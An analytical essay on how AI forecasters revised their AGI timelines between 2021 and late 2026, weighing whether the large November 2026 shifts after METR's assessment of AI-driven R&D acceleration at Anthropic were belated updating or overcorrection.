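Lifland's first five revisions all moved the median date for AGI earlier, by 10, 12, 3, 3 and 1 years. If each revision had been equally likely to go either way, all five would have gone in the same direction only one time in sixteen. The years that passed without AGI should also have pushed the median later. The sizes of the revisions are only weak evidence of partial adjustment. Each closed between a third and three fifths of the remaining distance to 2030, but 2030 is a target chosen in hindsight, and almost any series of shrinking steps fits some target. Lifland later moved the median from 2031 back to 2035.

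In 2021 Lifland roughly shared the view of Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, who put the median at about 2060. He also discounted earlier dates because he thought people interested in AI safety are selected for expecting AGI soon. By July 2022 he thought that he and the crowd had "badly underestimated" progress on two benchmarks, MATH and MMLU. He can't remember exactly why he had moved his date 12 years earlier by January 2024, but suggests faster progress such as GPT-4 and "perhaps further digesting" a revision that another forecaster, Ajeya Cotra, published in August 2022. If his memory is right, some of the revision's effect on his date took 17 months to appear. His next change came at least partly from spending time around people with earlier dates.

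Lifland also gave enough figures to track his probability of AGI by a fixed year, which is a better test than his median. He put the chance of AGI by 2036 at a little over 10% in 2021 and about 20% in July 2022. By mid-2024 his median was 2035, so his chance for 2036 had passed 50%. A probability should have at most a 1/x chance of growing x-fold, so in 2021 Lifland should have thought such a rise at most 20% likely. Events with a 20% chance often happen, so this is only a mild sign that his 2021 figure was too low or that he was slow to change it.

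A forecaster who adjusts a model's output can make the forecast slow to change again. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project's two models gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman coder, but Lifland said 2030 because he allowed for errors and omissions in the models. In January 2026, though, he adjusted in both directions, dating an Automated Coder about a year and a half later than the model did and Top-Expert-Dominating AI a year and a half earlier.

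### Kokotajlo's turns

Kokotajlo moved his date earlier four times, then later four times, then earlier again. If five earlier moves and four later ones were shuffled at random, they would form three or fewer runs of moves in the same direction only about 7% of the time. That suggests slow updating, but the result depends on how the moves are counted. Kokotajlo gave the end of 2029 in August 2025, "around 2030" in November, and December 2030 the following January. Treating those three readings as one revision raises the 7% to 33%. Lifland's eight moves also form three runs, which would happen by chance about 29% of the time. Because the two men work together and changed direction at about the same times, their combined records provide less evidence than those of two unconnected forecasters would.

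Between January 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median moved later by about three and a half years, and the passing of a year without AGI might explain one of those years. When he moved from 2027 to 2028 in February 2025, he credited an argument that Lifland and the forecaster Nikola Jurkovic were developing about how far benchmarks are from real work. He added that the argument probably convinced him because earlier events had already shaped his intuitions. One was the slowdown in gains from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Forecasters rarely explain their revisions this candidly. By his account, news had already changed his intuitions, but he didn't change his published forecast until an argument gave him a reason to.

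### Most forecasters turn at the same time

Other forecasters' records are shorter. Cotra's 2020 report on AI timelines put transformative AI in the early 2050s, and in August 2022, before ChatGPT's release, she moved her median to about 2040. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most famous researchers in the field, publicly shortened their timelines after the release. Hinton told the New York Times in May 2023 that he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. Bengio told a US Senate subcommittee that July that human-level AI, which he and others had thought was decades or even centuries away, might be only years away. Both had worked on neural networks for more than thirty years, but neither had published a series of dates before 2023 that would show whether their views had been changing gradually before they spoke.

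FutureSearch has the widest collection of individual records, a chart of 15 forecasters that includes Kokotajlo and Lifland, Cotra, Bengio, the Metaculus community, FutureSearch itself, and the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis. The milestone is AI that does most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people. The chart's maker admits that this stretches some people's definitions. The maker also rounded the forecasts to four dates to make the pattern visible.

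From 2023 to 2025, most of these forecasters moved their AGI dates earlier, with a few exceptions such as the researcher Tamay Besiroglu. During 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Metaculus, Amodei and the forecaster Peter Wildeford moved their dates later, and only Benjamin Todd moved his earlier. Everyone who revised between January and April 2026 moved their date earlier. FutureSearch links these changes in direction to which companies were setting the pace, first OpenAI, then xAI, Meta and Google, and then Anthropic.

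These turns look more like overshooting than slowness, because most of the people who moved their forecasts to later dates in 2025 partly reversed the change within months. Anyone who had left their forecast unchanged through 2025 would have needed a smaller correction by April 2026. FutureSearch's writer also partly admits to knowing which way the next revision will go, which by the martingale rule is a reason to revise now.

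### What METR found at Anthropic

On November 5, 2026, METR published the evidence behind the largest jump in these records. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research and development. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that a small team spent 11 weeks on the assessment. The team studied performance data for released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees.

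METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain this. It tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025. It saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year.

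The "twice" figure is uncertain. The speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Anthropic said it made its redactions to avoid helping competitors, and METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why a doubling would be a bigger deal than it sounds. Cotra now works at METR, but she did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. Her reasoning goes like this:

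1. AI improves through more computing power and through better methods. If better methods alone doubled overall progress, the methods must be improving more than twice as fast, perhaps two to three times allowing for uncertainty.
2. Better methods come from researchers' work and from computing power for experiments. If both matter about equally, the speed-up in researchers' work has to be roughly the square of that, or four to nine times.
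3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the pace takes still more. Cotra arrives at something like ten times.

That is close to the twelve times Anthropic's staff had reported informally. She writes that the naive extrapolation points to much earlier dates than most outside researchers, including the AI Futures Project, had projected.

### Who moved in November 2026

Five days later Lifland and colleagues published their new forecasts. They inferred from METR's figures that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Their August model had given this less than a 4% chance even with Kokotajlo's settings. They still used the model, but kept only the simulated futures in which the speed-up had reached 1.7 times by November 2026. In those futures, the median arrival date for a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) was February 2027. Also requiring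 a speed-up of 1.2 times in May made the date later, because progress then had to be accelerating less steeply.

The group also tried simpler methods, some of which ignore any further acceleration:

| Method | SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in staff's reported speed-up | Mid-2028 |

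All things considered, all of them now expect an SAR in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down, and they give a 35% to 65% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028. They published in a hurry, warned of possible errors, and could not determine why the model had been wrong.

Lifland moved furthest. In August, Lifland and colleagues had put his median date for an Automated Coder at January 2030, Brendan Halstead's at January 2029 and Kokotajlo's at November 2027. Less than three months later, all three expected an SAR in 2027. An SAR must also be an Automated Coder, so Lifland's date for an Automated Coder had moved at least two years earlier.

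Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, also changed his forecast a great deal. In 2023, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Paul Christiano* described his dates as relatively modest, with a 15% chance by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2040. In a second interview with the same host (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he gave superintelligence perhaps a one in three chance of arriving within a year if the laboratories don't slow down. He stressed that he was speaking for himself. The two forecasts may not describe exactly the same milestone. If they do, and if Christiano had spread his 15% evenly over the years to 2030, his estimate for the year after the second interview has risen about fourteenfold, from about 2.4%. In 2023 he should have given a rise that large at most a 7% chance. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover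 risk next year at about 10%*, reports that he pointed to METR's finding and to hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month.

The podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, had announced a change in his own view three days before that interview came out. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, says that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least the better part of a decade away. He now expects it by 2030 and thinks 2027 is plausible. AI's success with well-defined mathematical problems persuaded him most, because he thinks AI research rewards the same persistence and wide reading. Laboratories want methods that measurably work and have little use for deep theory. He had changed his mind gradually over about three months, much of it in arguments on and off his podcast, before publishing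 the essay.

### Late, or too quick?

Zvi Mowshowitz based his complaint that people were "fixing their failure to update previously" on evidence they could already have seen. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), gives examples. Six weeks before METR published, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5. It gave a figure of about 1.7 in the documentation for one of its smaller Haiku models. Yet METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt, one of the best-informed outsiders, had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Mowshowitz had not expected them to be surprised, and he made only a slight revision himself because he had already made his large one.

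Mowshowitz still did not go as far as the AI Futures Project. He puts the chance of an SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and would be surprised, though not shocked, if nobody had built something close to one by the end of 2028. This fits his worry that some people who were slow to update are now overcorrecting.

Karthik Tadepalli, who writes the newsletter Beyond Imitation, thinks the overshoot is the larger problem. His own record contains a quick move and a quick reversal. He published an explainer that largely endorsed METR's findings, then took part of that back about two weeks later in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026).

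Tadepalli's first objection is that METR measured progress at automating AI research, which is not the step that people who expect superintelligence to take decades mostly doubt. They mostly doubt the next step, from an AI that is superb at AI research to one that beats experts at everything, because other fields may need data that can only be gathered in the real world. METR's work doesn't address that doubt, so it should not change their views much. The objection seems right, and it affects the 35% to 65% figure for Top-Expert-Dominating AI far more than the date for an SAR.

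Tadepalli also disputes how much of the speed-up AI caused. METR ruled out training compute as the main explanation, but not experimental compute, and a company whose researchers had become more productive would naturally give them more compute for experiments. If experimental compute grew at twice its usual rate, a model by Greenblatt predicts that overall progress would be 1.24 times as fast with no extra help from AI.

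Tadepalli calculates that if AI really made each researcher seven times faster, Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than give up its best models. His calculation assumes that fifty people do only about seven times as much as one, because research is hard to divide up. He doubts that Anthropic's researchers would agree. OpenAI put a similar question to its own staff. The median researcher would have given up 40% of headcount to use the newest AI instead of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. That implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times, and overall progress only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast.

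Multiplying Tadepalli's two effects gives a little under 1.4 times, well short of METR's estimate of 2. He expects that AI helps more than OpenAI's survey implies, which would close some of the gap. Outsiders can't tell whether METR's estimate is too high or something in the redacted evidence accounts for the rest.

METR's uncertainty also limits how far forecasters should change their estimates. Suppose that in August a forecaster thought a speed-up of about 1.2 times was most likely by November, near the middle of Greenblatt's range, with a 4% chance of 1.7 or more. METR's work then implies 1.7, with an error about as wide as its stated range of 1.3 to 3. If both uncertainties are bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, and METR's range covers 90% of the probability, the forecaster's new estimate should be about 1.4. The AI Futures model's date of February 2027 assumes 1.7.

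The group can reply that a forecast that gave 1.7 such a low chance may have been badly built and so deserve little weight, and Kokotajlo and his colleagues do think their model was wrong. METR had also seen stronger evidence than it could publish. Both points support moving further than 1.4, but neither shows that 1.7 is the right place to stop. Lifland and his colleagues seem to have allowed for this, since their overall forecast is later than the filtered model's.

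### What was public before November

Three explanations could account for a jump like November's. The evidence may have come in one lump, people may have been late to act on evidence they already had, or they may have moved because others did. How much of each was at work depends on what anyone could have read before November 5:

| When | What became public |
|---|---|
| April 2026 | Anthropic's staff report that AI makes them about four times faster at coding |
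| September | OpenAI: the tenth of its researchers who use AI most had gone from about $1,000 to over $7,000 of coding agents a day during the summer |
| September | Anthropic: Claude led more than 26% of its AI research work in August, up from under 1% in February |
| Late September | Anthropic estimates that its progress has sped up at least 1.5 times |
| Early November | Anthropic tells investors it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration |

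Much of the evidence was therefore already available, and some of the November dates were based on nothing else. Todd extrapolated Anthropic's figures on how much research Claude leads, and found Claude leading most of it by mid-2027 and close to full automation by the end of that year. The AI Futures Project got late 2027 by the same method. A reader could have made this extrapolation in September without inside access to Anthropic.

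Before November, though, all these figures came from companies that benefit from looking fast. METR may have contributed mainly by making the companies' claims believable. A forecaster who thought in September that Anthropic's figures had a 30% chance of being right should have moved about 30% of the way then, and the rest of the way when METR confirmed them, so a large jump in November would be justified. Not moving at all in September would not be, but it's impossible to tell whether the AI Futures Project did this, because it published nothing between August and November. A quarterly schedule combines three months of news into one revision even if the forecasters' beliefs changed every week.

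Kokotajlo's August forecast shows how this discounting works. Staff in Anthropic's survey reported coding four times faster, but he used two times. He had some reason to, since a METR study in February had found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, though METR thought its volunteers had biased that figure downward. The survey trend implied that the excess speed-up was doubling every 3.6 months, but he used five months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought it was slower. With the staff's numbers, the same simple formula gives an Automated Coder in about June 2027 instead of May 2028. OpenAI's survey supports his decision to discount, but by METR's November estimate he discounted too much, partly because he deferred to two colleagues with later dates.

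METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) supports Anthropic's conclusion that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold that the company thought they had not reached. If METR is right, Anthropic was also behind, despite having the most information, which makes it harder to blame outsiders for carelessness.

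The forecasters who revised their dates in November were also in close contact. Cotra thanked Greenblatt, Kokotajlo and Lifland for their comments on her post. Patel worked on his essay with Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and then interviewed Christiano. The mathematician Olle Häggström was already shortening his timelines when he heard that interview. In *Timelines are getting crazy short*, Häggström (2026) writes that the interview added "further fuel" and gives Christiano's standing as a reason to take it seriously. Such links existed before November. Cotra, Kokotajlo and the researcher Ege Erdil discussed AGI dates in *ai timelines* in 2023, and one reader later described their own position as about halfway between Cotra's and Kokotajlo's. Because of these links, the five November revisions are much weaker evidence than five independent ones would be, though the new dates could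 still be right.

Others weighed the same evidence differently, and not all of them followed. Naam found that the tasks OpenAI's AI could finish in real work grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend implied. Metaculus' median for general AI moved only a few months. Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, debated Kokotajlo at the end of November, and *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that they agreed on more than expected. Kokotajlo thought AI research was slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that AI would be more competent than any human expert before 2029, and his median for full automation was 2040. He doubts that better software alone, with a fixed stock of computers and data, can keep driving further software improvements for long, and METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic could not settle the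 question.
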